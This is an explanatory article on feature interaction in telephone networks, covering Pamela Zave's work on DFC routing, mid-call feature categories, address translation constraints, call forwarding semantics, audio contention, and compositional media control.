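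The patent application's version of the feature, Switch Phones, keeps both callers. It sits on the telephone's side of Call Waiting and moves all the subscriber's calls at once. It also briefly holds a three-way conference between the old telephone, the new one and the person at the other end, so that nobody misses part of the conversation. The new telephone has a different number, but Goguen, Smith and Zave (2013), in *Method and apparatus for providing personal mobility features in a telecommunications environment*, describe features that keep showing the other party the subscriber's preferred identifier after a move.

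### Eight places for a feature

Features that act during call setup usually do one job and then become transparent. Call Waiting, Three-Way Calling and Switch Phones change the shape of the usage while people are talking. *About Feature Interaction*, a list of papers on Zave's website, calls the interactions of such mid-call features the "most difficult and most mysterious" kind. The scheme that Zave presented at a conference in 2011 and in the patent application is meant to control these interactions.

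Once two people are talking, it hardly matters who called whom, so a mid-call feature should be in both the source and the target zone. Zave's FAQ describes what happens otherwise. Bob can use Three-Way Calling if he dials Alice by hand, but not if he clicks on her number in a web page, even though he is talking to her on the same telephone. Click-to-Dial systems commonly call both people, which makes Bob a callee, so he would not have a feature that was only in his source zone.

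When Bob has a feature that joins calls, the designer must decide how many copies of each of his other features he needs and which calls each copy should cover. Call blocking has to examine each new caller separately, so it needs a copy for every incoming call. Parallel Ringing, which rings several of Bob's telephones at once, should run only when the network first tries to find him. If it ran again for a waiting call, his home telephone would ring while he was talking at work. Zave sorts a subscriber's features into eight categories by how many copies they need and which calls those copies cover.

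| Category | What its features cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Per incoming call | Each call the subscriber receives | Call blocking, voicemail |
| Per outgoing call | Each call the subscriber places | Speed Dialing, screening |
| Multi-call | The joining of several calls | Call Waiting, Three-Way Calling |
| Omniscient | Everything the subscriber says and hears, on any call or telephone | Recording |
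| Multi-device | The joining of several telephones | Switch Phones, Add Video |
| First contact | The first attempt to reach the subscriber | Parallel Ringing |
| Per incoming device | Each telephone the subscriber calls from | None given |
| Per outgoing device | Each telephone the network connects to | Answer Confirm |

The categories run roughly from the network at the top of the table to the subscriber's telephones at the bottom. The category an engineer assigns to a feature determines its order relative to features in other categories and the number of copies. For example, a recording feature has to lie between the boxes that join calls and those that join telephones. Otherwise, it could miss a caller or lose the conversation when Bob moved to another telephone.

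Answer Confirm shows why some features belong to one telephone. If Bob's home telephone has an answering machine, the machine may pick up during Parallel Ringing, and the network will stop ringing his mobile as if Bob had answered. Answer Confirm prompts whoever picks up to press a key, and reports an answer only if somebody does.

The scheme also prevents people from using Three-Way Calling to bypass call screening. Suppose Alice's child, who can't dial 909 from the family telephone, waits for a friend to ring, then flashes and dials 909 with Three-Way Calling. The friend's call came in through Alice's target zone. If the Three-Way box continued from there, the new call would never pass through her screening box, which is in the source zone. Zave therefore uses a routing command called `reverse`, which exchanges the source and target of an existing internal call and switches to the opposite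 zone. The router then treats the new call as one placed by Alice's number and sends it through her outgoing features. AT&T lists reverse routing among the differences between later versions of DFC and the original.

Switch Phones would create a similar loophole, because a subscriber could "move" a conversation to a forbidden number, connecting the other person to it. Zave adds a Device Blocking feature to check the new number. Both loopholes exist only because of features that act mid-call, so testing screening on ordinary calls would not reveal them.

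### What the designer still has to choose

Some features fit more than one category, and the scheme doesn't determine which is right. One version of Do Not Disturb asks callers whether their call is important and lets the important ones through. If it is a first-contact feature, one important call lets through everyone else who calls during that conversation, on the reasoning that Bob has already been disturbed. If it works per incoming call, each new caller has to answer the question. The program is the same in both cases, and only its place in the usage differs.

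Talk Limits, which restricts a subscriber's minutes, has the same ambiguity. If Bob spends half an hour in a conference with Alice and Carol, an omniscient version would count 30 minutes, and a version with a copy for each call would count 60 in total. A parent limiting a teenager's time on the phone would want the 30-minute count, though someone rationing the use of the network might want the 60-minute one.

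Engineers must also order features within a category by hand. Speed Dialing and screening, for example, are both per-outgoing-call features, but screening has to come second. The categories do save engineers the substantial work of ordering those two relative to Recording or Parallel Ringing. Zave advises against merging multi-device features in the way that suits Call Waiting and conferencing, because telephones and video screens do different jobs, so someone has to decide how to arrange the multi-device features in a tree.

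Zave says that these interactions are "intrinsic to the functions of mid-call features" rather than created by DFC, and that every implementation has to manage them. This argument is stronger than the one about the flash, since adding a button wouldn't settle how to count Bob's minutes. But some of the difficulty does come from the underlying technology. Several calls now share the one connection to Bob's telephone, while the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which internet telephony uses to set up calls, assumes one call per connection. For instance, after a device reports an answer, it isn't allowed to send a "ringing" signal on the same connection, although a person adding someone to a conversation needs to know that the new telephone is ringing.

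Zave's FAQ describes a similar case. Carol answers a call from Bob and uses Three-Way Calling to add Alice. Her internet telephone plays a ringing tone when it receives the right signal, but a feature along the way discards that signal as an error because the conversation has already begun. Carol hears nothing, concludes that Three-Way Calling is broken and gives up, even though each box may have followed its protocol correctly.

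The scheme controls which features apply largely through telephone numbers. Bob has a personal number, which callers use, and each of his telephones has a device number, which needn't be public. Emergency calls go straight to a device number, so they bypass Do Not Disturb and the other features attached to the personal number. When an incoming call first reaches the Switch Phones box, it continues with Bob's personal number in the target field, and the router includes Parallel Ringing. When Bob later moves to his mobile, the box puts the mobile's device number in that field instead, and the router leaves Parallel Ringing out.

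## Forwarding and hidden numbers: rules for changing addresses

Suppose Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Alice calls Bob. One version of Call Forwarding that Zave describes changes the target field from Bob's number to Carol's and the source field from Alice's number to Bob's, on the grounds that Bob is responsible for this leg of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks the source, finds Bob's number and lets Alice through. If Carol misses the call and later uses Call Return, it dials Bob's number, and Bob's forwarding sends the call back to Carol.

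The forwarding box in the earlier example copied Alice's number unchanged, so Carol's features treated the call as coming from Alice. This behavior depended on the box's programmer. Preventing the failure by construction requires a rule about which addresses a feature may replace and what it may replace them with.

In address translation, a feature replaces the source or target address of a call. This disturbs other features because addresses have several uses. People and features use them to identify the other party, as Carol's blocking feature did, and to contact that party again, as Call Return did. The router also uses them to decide which features run.

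Forbidding address translation would avoid these problems but also remove some useful features. A physician who calls a patient from home may want the patient's telephone to show the number of the practice. This keeps the home number private, and the patient is more likely to recognise the caller. If the patient rings back that evening, the call goes to the physician's professional number, where a Find Me feature can locate the physician, who may have left home by then. Zave counts this among the good feature interactions.

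Ideal address translation permits the physician's feature and excludes Bob's. *Ideal Address Translation* (Zave, 2003) presents it as a set of rules that need no explicit cooperation among features. *Address translation in telecommunication features* (Zave, 2004) covers it at greater length, including what to do about features that break the rules. The underlying model generalises DFC, and according to *About Feature Interaction*, the results also apply to the protocols that carry e-mail.

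### Request chains

A request is a message that asks for a connection and carries a source address and a target address. A request chain is the series of requests that leads from one device to another, module by module. It begins at the interface module of the caller's device, passes through a source region and a target region, and ends at the interface module of the callee's device. Each address can have one source feature module, which handles requests from that address, and one target feature module, which handles requests to it, but both are optional.

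Zave simplified the DFC router to make the results more widely applicable. Where the 1998 router works through a list of boxes, this one has only a mode, which starts as "source":

1. In source mode, the router sends the request to the source feature module of the source address. If the address has none, the router switches to target mode.
2. In target mode, it sends the request to the target feature module of the target address. If the address has none, it switches to end mode.
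3. In end mode, it sends the request to the target's interface module, or to an error module if the target has no device.

When a source module continues the chain with a new source address, the router stays in source mode and looks for the new address's module. If the source address is unchanged, the router moves to target mode. The target region works the same way, except that the router moves to end mode when a module leaves the target address unchanged.

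Suppose the physician's home telephone is 410 and the professional number is 400. The patient has a personal number, 500, which currently leads to a mobile, 511.

| Request | Source | Target | Router sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 500 | Source module of 410, which changes the source to 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 500 | Source module of 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 500 | Target module of 500, which changes the target to 511 |
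| 4 | 400 | 511 | The patient's mobile |

Changing the source address adds new features to the chain only while the chain is in the source region. Bob's forwarding module is in the target region, so when it writes Bob's number into the source field, none of Bob's source features run. Carol's phone therefore displays Bob's number without any of his modules having checked whether it should be shown.

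### From telephones to roles

Zave sorts addresses by what they identify, such as a device, a person, a group or a role. These categories are partially ordered from concrete to abstract. By definition, a person is more abstract than the device where that person happens to be, a group is more abstract than a person who represents it, and a public role is more abstract than a private identity. Bob's and Carol's personal addresses belong to the same category, so neither is more abstract than the other.

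Most translations move an address up or down this order.

| The more abstract address identifies | On the caller's side, a feature | On the callee's side, a feature |
|---|---|---|
| A group, such as a sales team | Presents the caller as a member of the group | Picks someone to represent the group |
| A person who moves about | Replaces the telephone's address with the person's | Finds the telephone where the person is |
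| A role, such as a physician | Lets the caller assume the role | Finds whoever holds the role |

Each address also has one or more owners, who have rights and responsibilities over it and know the secret, such as a password, that authenticates them.

### Six principles, some of them in conflict

For Zave, privacy means that people should be able to conceal a more private address they own behind a more public one they own. Authenticity means that nobody should be able to pose as the owner of someone else's address. These goals conflict because a feature that can hide its user's number could also let an impostor display a bank's. The principles balance them by letting people hide only behind addresses they own, as the physician does with 400.

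The routing algorithm helps enforce this. After the home telephone's module writes 400 into the source field, the request goes to the source module of 400, which can require a password before it continues the chain. An impostor who used the same trick would also need the password, provided that the owner of 400 has set up a module to require it.

Reversibility means that someone who calls back the source address of a chain should reach the entity that started it. The physician's patient should reach the physician rather than the telephone at home, because the patient receives the most abstract source address in the chain.

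Reproducibility would go further by guaranteeing that anyone who calls the same entity twice reaches the same representative. This would help a customer who is halfway through a complicated order with Bob in the sales group. But it conflicts with mobility and with a group's freedom to choose who answers. If Bob has gone home by the second call, the group's feature should choose someone else. Ideal address translation is not designed to guarantee reproducibility.

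Boundedness requires a limit on the number of source and target feature modules in a chain, which prevents endless forwarding. Monotonicity means that within each region, the modules of more concrete addresses should be nearer the outer end, where the device is, than the modules of more abstract addresses.

Monotonicity matters when features compete. Suppose Alice calls a sales group, the group's feature picks Bob, and Bob's mobile is off. Bob's personal voicemail then offers to take a message, although it would be much better for the group's feature to try another representative. In a monotonic chain, the group's module is always on the caller's side of Bob's. Engineers can therefore give groups priority over people with one convention, such as passing a token along the chain that gives its holder permission to act, and neither module's programmer needs to know about the other module.

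Zave calls privacy, authenticity, reversibility and boundedness "proto-requirements" because they are informal. She says nobody would have discovered them yet without the clarity of the architecture. Other designs might achieve the same goals differently.

### Three constraints

Ideal address translation consists of three constraints on feature modules:

- **Constraint 1:** target feature modules must leave the chain's source address alone.
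- **Constraint 2s:** a source feature module may replace the source address only with a more abstract one.
- **Constraint 2t:** a target feature module may replace the target address only with a more concrete one.

A source module may also change the target address, as Speed Calling does.

Constraint 1 rules out both failures in the opening example. Bob's forwarding module is in the target region, so it must leave Alice's number in the source field. Carol's blocking feature then finds Alice on its list and stops the call. If Carol had no such block and missed the call, Call Return would dial Alice.

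The feature's designer wrote Bob's number in the source field because Bob had agreed to be responsible for the second leg. The network can record that responsibility separately. Zimmer and Atlee (2005), in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features*, require billing information for each address a call passes through, and by default charge the forwarding address for the leg it adds. The source field then only has to identify the caller.

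The constraints also support two guarantees with short proofs.

**Source privacy.** If the source module of an address s₁ changes the source to s₂, no module further down the chain receives s₁ as a source address. Constraint 2s requires s₂ to be more abstract than s₁, and any later change in the source region must produce a still more abstract address. No address is more abstract than itself, so s₁ can't reappear. In the target region, constraint 1 keeps the source unchanged, so no request that reaches the patient's features has 410 in its source field. By the same argument in reverse, constraint 2t hides the patient's mobile number from the modules that come before its own in the target region.

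**Boundedness.** If no ascending series of categories has more than k levels, a chain has at most k source modules and k target modules. With devices, people and groups, k is 3, so a chain has at most six feature modules. The limit holds because each new source module belongs to a more abstract address than the one before it, and target addresses descend through the same levels. In DFC itself, an address can have several boxes in a zone, so the limit applies to addresses, and the number of boxes can be higher.

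If Bob and Carol forward their calls to each other, the 1998 routing rules let the forwarding chain grow forever. Constraint 2t excludes this loop because each address would have to be more concrete than the other.

A less obvious loop arises when a company gives its office workers a Mobility service. Alice's office number forwards to the service, which forwards each call to the location listed in her personal data. Whenever that location is her office, the call loops between the office number and the service. Each forwarding rule is sensible on its own, and tests run while Alice was travelling would not reveal the loop. Forwarding from the office telephone to the service breaks constraint 2t because it goes from a device to a person. The company can fix this by making the published number Alice's personal address and giving her desk telephone its own device number.

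### What the constraints leave to the features

The constraints limit how a module may translate an address, but they don't require any module to translate one. In Zave's e-mail example, Bob corresponds with Alice as anon@remailer, and a remailer, a service that hides its users' addresses, forwards her messages to Bob@host2. When Bob goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply, it goes out with Bob@host2 as its source, so Alice learns who he is. This reply breaks none of the three constraints. AT&T's *Method for address translation in telecommunication features* describes a solution in which a source feature module for Bob@host2 changes the source to the anonymous address. The reply then goes through the remailer, which checks that the sender may use that address. Bob still needs some way to limit this change to the right correspondents, such as a separate address that he uses only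 for anonymous mail.

Modules also send addresses in the messages they exchange after a request, and AT&T adds a constraint on these messages for each region. A source module may not send downstream any alternative source address more concrete than its own, and a target module may not send upstream any target address more concrete than its own. A module may still reveal its own address, so its owner can choose to be visible.

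This protection weakens call screening. In the earlier case of the child who dials a friend to reach 909, Alice's screening box could stop the call only by checking the number that the last line's box sends back. If the friend's personal number leads to a telephone at 909, the added constraint forbids the friend's module from passing that number upstream, so Alice's box cannot block the call. In 1995 Zave had sided with the parent, arguing that the system should block a call if a screened number appears anywhere on its path. No order of boxes can both hide the friend's number and let Alice's box check it, and the later rules favour the person who wants to hide a number.

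### Forwarding between equals

When Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol, the right outcome depends, as in the earlier example, on whether Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, or he is on holiday and Alice is using his office.

Zave (1995) solved this in *Secrets of call forwarding*, before DFC existed. Zave distinguishes two situations that both go by the name "call forwarding". In "follow me" forwarding, people expect to be somewhere else and want their calls to reach them there. In "delegate" forwarding, they expect to be unavailable and want someone else to take responsibility for their calls. The forwarded-to number stands for a telephone in the first situation and for a subscriber in the second.

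The specification records two destinations for each call, a telephone and a subscriber. Delegating a call changes both. Follow-me forwarding changes only the telephone, so the call is still for the same person, and any forwarding set up by the telephone's usual owner does not apply.

| Situation | Step | Telephone | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is Alice's secretary | A caller dials Alice | Alice's | Alice |
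| | Alice delegates to Bob | Bob's | Bob |
| | Bob's calls follow him to Carol's desk | Carol's | Bob |
| Alice has borrowed Bob's office | A caller dials Alice | Alice's | Alice |
| | Alice's calls follow her to Bob's desk | Bob's | Alice |

In the second situation Bob has delegated to Carol, but the system never consults his settings because the call is not for him.

Zave applies the same distinction to Do Not Disturb, proposing Do Not Ring, which protects a telephone, and Vacation Protection, which stops calls for a subscriber. With Vacation Protection, someone on holiday can avoid returning to a pile of messages while a housesitter still receives their own calls, which follow them to the house. A busy line needs only delegate forwarding, because if Bob's telephone is busy, Bob is presumably the one talking on it, and there is nowhere to follow him.

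Zave rejected leaving such questions to subscribers as options, since it seemed unreasonable to ask them what the experts could not answer. But a subscriber does know whether they are going to another desk or handing over their calls. Separating the two cases turns three standard forwarding features into five. Ten years later Zimmer and Atlee also recommended splitting features that serve both purposes, and they put the two halves at different places in the order. A feature that keeps looking for the same person goes next to the subscriber, so that the chain includes the person's other features before it continues to a new address. A delegating feature can go further out because those features are no longer needed.

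In ideal address translation, follow-me forwarding satisfies constraint 2t because it goes from a person to a device. When Alice's personal number translates to the device number of Bob's desk telephone, the router does not include the features of Bob's personal number. Delegation goes from one person to another, so it stays at the same level and constraint 2t forbids it. If Bob was delegating to Carol in the opening example, the strict rules exclude both the forwarding and the change of source.

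Zave acknowledged in a 2003 talk that a constraint is deliberately too strong in "one legitimate case". The talk does not name the case, but delegation is probably the best candidate. A rule that allowed sideways steps unconditionally would let Bob and Carol forward to each other forever, so the strong version is simpler to state and prove things about.

Zave's own list of good interactions includes a feature that breaks constraint 1 if the constraint is read literally, because it changes the source address of an incoming call. Bob has a Personal Directory that translates nicknames into numbers, and when Alice calls, it changes the caller identification from her number to "Alice". The change need not do any harm if Call Return sends its calls through the directory, which turns the nickname back into a number, and if the blocking feature receives the call before the directory does. The directory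 could also satisfy the constraint by leaving the source field alone and sending the nickname as a display label. Forwarding from Bob to Carol has no such workaround.

The 1995 specification gives delegation a weaker rule, which is that no chain of delegations may lead back to the number where it started. This rule ensures that routing ends. If a number's length is the largest number of delegation steps that anyone could take from it, each delegation moves the call to a number with a smaller length. The delegations must run out because a length can't fall below zero. Follow-me forwarding can't cause a loop because the system never applies it twice in a row for the same subscriber. Zave's proof uses the length of the unique path from each number. A subscriber who delegates busy calls to one person and unanswered calls to another has two paths, but the argument also works with the longest path.

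The weaker rule preserves some of the guarantees. Routing still ends because no address can recur, but the limit now depends on how many people have delegated rather than on the number of levels. Reversibility and source privacy also still hold, because constraints 1 and 2s don't refer to target addresses.

The rule against loops is harder to check than Constraint 2t, which concerns only one module and two addresses, because a search for loops has to follow everybody's delegations. Zave conceded that maintaining the rule might take too many resources, and that the check could be unreliable because people change their forwarding while calls are in progress. If Bob and Carol use different companies, each company would also need the other's data. The fallback is an older method, a fixed limit on the number of forwarding steps, which stops loops but would also cut off a legitimate chain that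 exceeded the limit.

Alice could also avoid the problem by publishing a group address for her office, with herself and Bob as its representatives. A call to the office would then go down to Bob, which constraint 2t permits. This works only for callers who use the new address, and people who already have Alice's personal number may keep dialling it for years.

### Features that break the rules

Real networks contain old features and old address mappings that ignore the constraints. Zave also attributes violations to inadequate infrastructure, unwise optimisations and connections to untrusted networks. Engineers can adapt the reasoning to the exceptions, work out which properties still hold, or enforce the constraints only in a part of the network they control.

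Tracing works quite well because the constraints do separate jobs, so a feature that breaks one of them doesn't cancel every guarantee.

| Constraint broken | Example | What may fail | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob's forwarding writes his number over Alice's | Carol's block, Call Return, and checks on who owns the source address | The limits on source and target modules |
| 2s | A sales group's module replaces the group's address with the salesperson's own number | Source privacy and the limit on source modules | Privacy of target addresses and the limit on target modules |
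| 2t | Alice's office number forwards to her personal address | Privacy of target addresses and the limit on target modules | Source privacy and reversibility |

Enforcing the constraints within one subnetwork is worthwhile, since even a subnetwork can have very complicated feature interactions, but calls that cross its boundary can still cause problems. A call from an untrusted network can arrive with any source address its sender chooses, and the source modules that might have demanded a password are outside the subnetwork. Forwarding can also loop through the outside network. If Bob's personal number leads to a telephone on another company's network, and that company forwards the call back to Bob's personal number, the loop never ends, even though every visit to Bob's own network obeys the constraints. A limit on forwarding steps would help only if both networks passed on the count.

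In *A Formal Model of Addressing for Interoperating Networks*, Zave (2005) went on to model connected networks. Frias, Lopez Pombo and Moscato (2007) used that model as a test case for Dynamite, a tool that helps people prove statements about specifications written in the modelling language Alloy.

A programmer can also reproduce the opening failure without breaking any constraint, because the constraints apply within a chain and the model allows a chain to begin or end at a feature module. Suppose Bob's forwarding feature accepts Alice's call as though it were the final destination, places a new call from Bob to Carol, and joins the two voice channels. Each chain obeys all three constraints, but the source field that reaches Carol's blocking feature still contains Bob's number. In DFC, a feature sends the command `update` to continue Alice's call and `new` to start another. Conference features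 legitimately start new chains, so the router can't forbid the practice. Engineers therefore need a further convention that forwarding always continues the chain it receives.

The two-chain version also shows that an address field may reveal little about who is on the line. Zave's 2003 model described how routing builds a usage, but not what happens when features later switch or join calls. If Bob flashes to leave Alice and talk to Dave, the router does nothing because both chains already exist, and the constraints don't determine whose number Bob's telephone should show. Zave hoped to extend the model to such usages and prove that the displayed address correctly identifies the person at the other end.

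## Tones and speech: the channel every feature can hear

Addresses and status messages travel on signalling channels, where each box controls what it passes on. Many features also use the voice channel, playing recorded questions that the caller answers by speaking or by pressing keys, which send tones. This method, called in-band signalling, needs no special equipment, so a feature in the network can use it with any telephone.

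A box that receives a message can keep it, as voicemail kept the busy signal that Call Forwarding on Busy needed. But a transparent box joins the voice channels on its two sides, so a tone travels the length of the chain and every listening box hears it at once. By the time one box has recognised the tone, the others have heard it too, so being nearer to Bob's telephone gives a box priority for his messages but not for his tones.

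One of the bad interactions on Zave's list occurs when a traveller uses Credit Card Calling to reach his voicemail. Many voicemail systems use the # key as a command, but the credit-card feature treats # as the signal to start another call, so pressing it ends the traveller's call to voicemail.

A box can withhold tones if it is in the middle of the conversation and processes the sound, but then nobody beyond it gets them. In another of Zave's examples, a family sets up a conference with N-Way Calling and adds their travel company, whose menu needs key presses. N-Way Calling absorbs tones because it uses them for its own commands, such as muting a speaker, so the family can't use the menu and probably doesn't know why.

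In 1998, Jackson and Zave proposed an inhibit message as a remedy, which a box sends on the signalling channel to stop other boxes from listening. The voicemail system would send one when the traveller's call arrives, and the credit-card box would then ignore #.

The remedy somewhat reduces modularity. It works only if every feature that needs tones sends the message and every feature that listens for them obeys it, so the programmers of both have to allow for features they may never have seen. Another company's voicemail system may not send the message at all. While the message is in force, voicemail has full priority, so the traveller can't use # to make another call and may have to hang up and enter the card details again. Still, an inhibit message doesn't refer to any particular feature, so it reduces modularity less than the special messages that Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling needed.

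### Taking turns to speak

Features can also play voice prompts over one another. Suppose Alice makes a collect call to Bob's company. The collect-call feature asks for her name, the company's menu asks how to direct the call, and Bob's Do Not Disturb feature asks whether the call is urgent. If two of these prompts play at the same time, Alice may understand neither.

*Audio feature interactions in Voice-over-IP* (Zave, 2007) analyses audio clashes between features, and *Method and apparatus for managing audio contention in networks* (Zave, 2010), a patent application filed in 2008, sets out a method that prevents them. The method relies on signals that the boxes already exchange. A request for a connection travels towards the callee, and a success signal travels back when somebody answers. The method treats the two signals together as a token and lets a box play audio only while it holds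 the token, which gives five states.

| State | What has happened | What the box may do with sound |
|---|---|---|
| A | The box has the request and hasn't passed it on, or its last attempt failed | Talk to the caller |
| B | The box has passed the request on and has no answer yet | Stay transparent |
| C | Success has come back, and the box hasn't passed it on | Talk to the callee and, separately, to the caller |
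| D | The box has passed success back | Stay transparent |
| E | The box has answered the call itself, as voicemail does | Talk to the caller |

The proof that one box's audio can't interfere with another's has two cases. If a box is in state A, every box nearer the caller has passed the request on and received no success, so each of those boxes is in state B and silent. If a box is in state C, the boxes nearer the caller are also in state B. Those nearer the callee have already sent success back, so each is either in state D and silent or in state E at the end of the chain.

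In Alice's call, the collect-call box asks her name and passes the request on. The menu and then Do Not Disturb each ask their question and pass the request on. Bob's telephone rings and he answers. The success signal goes back through Do Not Disturb and the menu, which both become transparent, and stops at the collect-call box, which asks Bob whether he will pay. If he refuses, the box ends the call to him, returns to state A and tells Alice. The three programmers needed to know the convention but didn't need to know about one another's features.

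A box in state C and a box in state E can use the channel at the same time, and Zave counts this as legitimate because they are the two parties to the exchange. The exchange may still be pointless, as when Bob's voicemail answers and the collect-call box prompts it to accept the charge.

### What counts as an answer

Alice asks a conference server to call her personal number at 2 p.m. The number has a Find Me feature, which plays "please wait while I locate Alice for you" while it searches for her at several telephones. The server reacts as if a person had answered and asks for a PIN. Nobody enters one, so the server disconnects before Alice can pick up.

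Another failure on Zave's list can happen without two features talking to the same caller. Find Me had to open a voice channel to play its announcement, and the server treated the open channel as proof that the search had succeeded. In a talk on the 2007 paper, Zave concludes that signals that control sound should be separate from signals that report the outcome of a call.

DFC already separates opening a voice channel from reporting success, but SIP uses the same response for both. Zave therefore adds a "preliminary" tag to any response that opens a voice channel without reporting success. Find Me would send a tagged response, and the conference server would wait for an untagged one before asking for a PIN.

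The tag helps only if the server understands it. The talk describes an "island" of features that all understand it, but Alice's conference company may well be outside that island. *Abstractions for Programming SIP Back-to-Back User Agents* (Zave, Bond and colleagues, 2009), a paper on a programming language for telephone features, says that other equipment ignores the tags, which makes it harder for features to tell cases apart but "causes no other harm". Telling the cases apart was Alice's whole problem, though, so a server that ignores the tag would still hang up.

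### What the token leaves alone

The token guarantee covers chains in which each box makes only one onward request at a time, and only to help the incoming request succeed. Parallel Ringing makes several at once, so Zave treats its box as the end of one chain and the beginning of several others. Towards the caller, the box is in state A and plays a ringing tone. Towards each telephone, it behaves as in state B, except that no caller is listening. If one of those telephones has its own Do Not Disturb feature, the caller doesn't hear its question about urgency. The method prevents two voices from reaching the caller at once, but it doesn't let every feature reach the caller.

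Features that communicate with the callee still work on these branches. Answer Confirm, for example, plays its prompt in state C and holds back the success signal until somebody presses the key.

Calls that a feature adds after the first one succeeds are harder to handle, because the feature needs a clear voice path to its subscriber while adding them. Another box on that path may be in state C, may be adding a call of its own, or may have switched the subscriber's voice to somebody else. Zave's answer is that features add outgoing calls only when subscribers ask for them, so the user interface can make subscribers do one thing at a time. That is reasonable for Three-Way Calling, where Bob chooses when to add Carol, but it doesn't help with Call Waiting, where a new call can arrive at any moment.

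Added calls also need progress tones, like the ringing that Carol never heard when she tried to add Alice to her conversation with Bob. Under Zave's convention, the feature that adds the call must arrange these tones by signaling to a tone-generating box, which sits closer to the telephone than any other feature.

The # conflict also remains. The method lets a box in state B or D listen to the voice channel as long as it doesn't interfere with the sound, and some features depend on this. Sequential Find Me, for example, lets the caller press a key to give up on one telephone and try the next. The same rule lets the credit-card box listen for # in state D while voicemail, in state E, asks the traveller to press it. The call then ends even though both boxes follow the convention, so the traveller still needs something like the inhibit message.

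### Two servers, one conversation

In the description so far, sound passes through each box. In internet telephony, sound usually takes the shortest route between the two telephones, while the signalling passes through the servers that run the features. To join two voice channels, a server has to tell each telephone where to send its sound, but another server may be instructing the same telephone to send it elsewhere. *Compositional control of IP media* (Zave and Cheung, 2006) proposed a way to make the result correct however many servers are involved. A journal version followed in 2009.

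Suppose Bob has Call Waiting on one server and is talking to Alice. Dave calls using a prepaid card that runs on another server, and Bob switches to Dave. The patent *Method and apparatus for distributed compositional control of end-to-end media* (Cheung and Zave, 2013) describes such a case in four steps.

| Event | Servers send uncoordinated instructions | Servers use the protocol |
|---|---|---|
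| Bob switches to Dave | Bob and Dave talk, and Alice is on hold | The same |
| Dave's credit runs out | Dave talks to a payment machine, and Bob hears nothing | The same |
| Bob switches back to Alice | Bob and Alice talk, but the machine can't hear Dave | Bob and Alice talk, and Dave can still pay |
| Dave's payment goes through | Bob loses Alice and finds himself talking to Dave | Bob and Alice keep talking, and Dave is on hold |

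The middle column goes wrong because each server sends instructions without accounting for what the other is doing. When Bob switches back to Alice, the Call Waiting server tells Dave's telephone to stop sending sound, as it should for a caller on hold. The prepaid-card server forwards this instruction unchanged, and the payment machine stops receiving Dave's voice and key presses. If Dave finished paying just before that, the prepaid-card server then tells Bob's and Dave's telephones to send sound to each other. The Call Waiting server forwards that instruction unchanged too, which pulls Bob out of his conversation with Alice. Alice's telephone keeps sending sound to Bob's, which discards it.

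Some operators make all servers report to one central controller. According to the patent, the controller becomes a bottleneck, and servers run by different organisations may still act independently. Zave and Cheung leave control with the separate servers and change what a programmer can ask for.

### Goals instead of commands

Every signalling channel between two boxes has a separate section for each medium, such as voice or video. The end of a section inside a box is called a slot. Programmers control slots with four primitives, listed in Zave and Cheung's talk on the 2006 paper.

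| Primitive | Goal |
|---|---|
| `openSlot` | Open a channel through this slot |
| `holdSlot` | Accept a channel if the other end wants one, but let no sound flow |
| `closeSlot` | Close the channel |
| `flowLink` | Join two slots so that sound can flow between whatever lies beyond them |

A server uses `flowLink` to connect two people and `holdSlot` to put someone on hold. The talk describes these primitives as "goals, not commands", because the rest of the path may not respond as intended. To issue a command such as "send your sound to Dave", the sender would need to know the state of the whole connection. A timer may run out or Bob may press a key while an earlier change is still under way, so a slot can be in any state when a program gives it a new goal. The software behind the primitive checks the slot's state and works towards the goal from there. For example, if one side of a `flowLink`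 is open and the other is closed, the software tries to open the closed side.

Two telephones should have a voice channel between them if and only if an unbroken chain of signalling channels and flowLinks connects them. No server can create that voice channel by itself. Between Bob and Dave, the chain runs through the Call Waiting server and then the prepaid-card server. Either server can break the chain, and both must link their slots to complete it.

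When Dave's credit runs out, the prepaid-card server links Dave's slot to the payment machine's and holds the slot that leads to Bob. When Bob returns to Alice, the Call Waiting server links their two slots and holds the slot that leads to Dave. Dave's link to the machine is on a different path, so it is unaffected. Once Dave has paid, the prepaid-card server relinks his slot to the one that leads to Bob, but the path is still broken at the Call Waiting server, so Dave waits until Bob switches to him.

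A server's priority depends on its position. The Call Waiting server is next to Bob's telephone, so every path to Bob passes through it, and the prepaid-card server can reach Bob only if the Call Waiting server allows it. The prepaid-card server has the same control over paths to Dave. Engineers therefore place a feature closest to the telephone whose sound it should control.

Features can still be in the wrong order. Zave and colleagues describe a customer-service centre where a trainee can put a customer on hold and consult an expert. A second feature lets a supervisor listen to the trainee and whisper advice. If the supervisor's feature is nearer the trainee, the supervisor also hears the consultation. If the two features are swapped, the supervisor can't hear or join it. Both orders satisfy the rule about unbroken chains, but only the first is useful to the supervisor.

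The protocol also cannot ensure that a feature has the right goal. Zave's list includes a Call Waiting feature that interrupts every channel of the held person's call, although the video could have continued while the sound was on hold. Separate slots for voice and video make the better behaviour possible, but a programmer has to specify it.

### Descriptions that catch up

Each telephone sends a descriptor, which contains its network address and the sound formats it can receive. Servers keep a copy of the latest descriptor from each direction. The telephone at the other end answers with a selector, which names the format it will use. A special descriptor, `noMedia`, means "send me nothing", and servers use it to put calls on hold.

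Suppose Bob switches to Dave just as Dave's payment goes through, so that the Call Waiting server and the prepaid-card server create flowLinks at about the same time. The Call Waiting server passes Bob's telephone the latest descriptor it has from Dave's side, which is `noMedia`, so the telephone stays silent. Meanwhile, the prepaid-card server sends Dave's real descriptor towards Bob. When the Call Waiting server receives and forwards it, Bob's telephone answers with a selector and starts sending. The same thing happens independently in the other direction. The servers don't need to agree on which acted first, because newer information replaces any old information that arrives before it.

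In SIP, a change to the sound connection needs exclusive use of the signalling channel in both directions, and if two changes collide, both fail. Zave and Cheung calculated the average delay for a simultaneous switch by two servers, assuming 34 milliseconds for a message to travel and 20 for a server to respond. Their protocol takes 128 milliseconds. A version they built on SIP takes 378 milliseconds without a collision and 3,560 with one, long enough for Bob to conclude that the line is dead.

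### What the checking covered

Zave and Cheung specified the behaviour of whole paths in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must eventually happen or keep happening. When both ends of a path want to talk, the path must always return to a state in which each end has the other's latest descriptor and a selector that matches its own descriptor. The specification can't require the path to stay in that state, because either end may send a new descriptor at any time.

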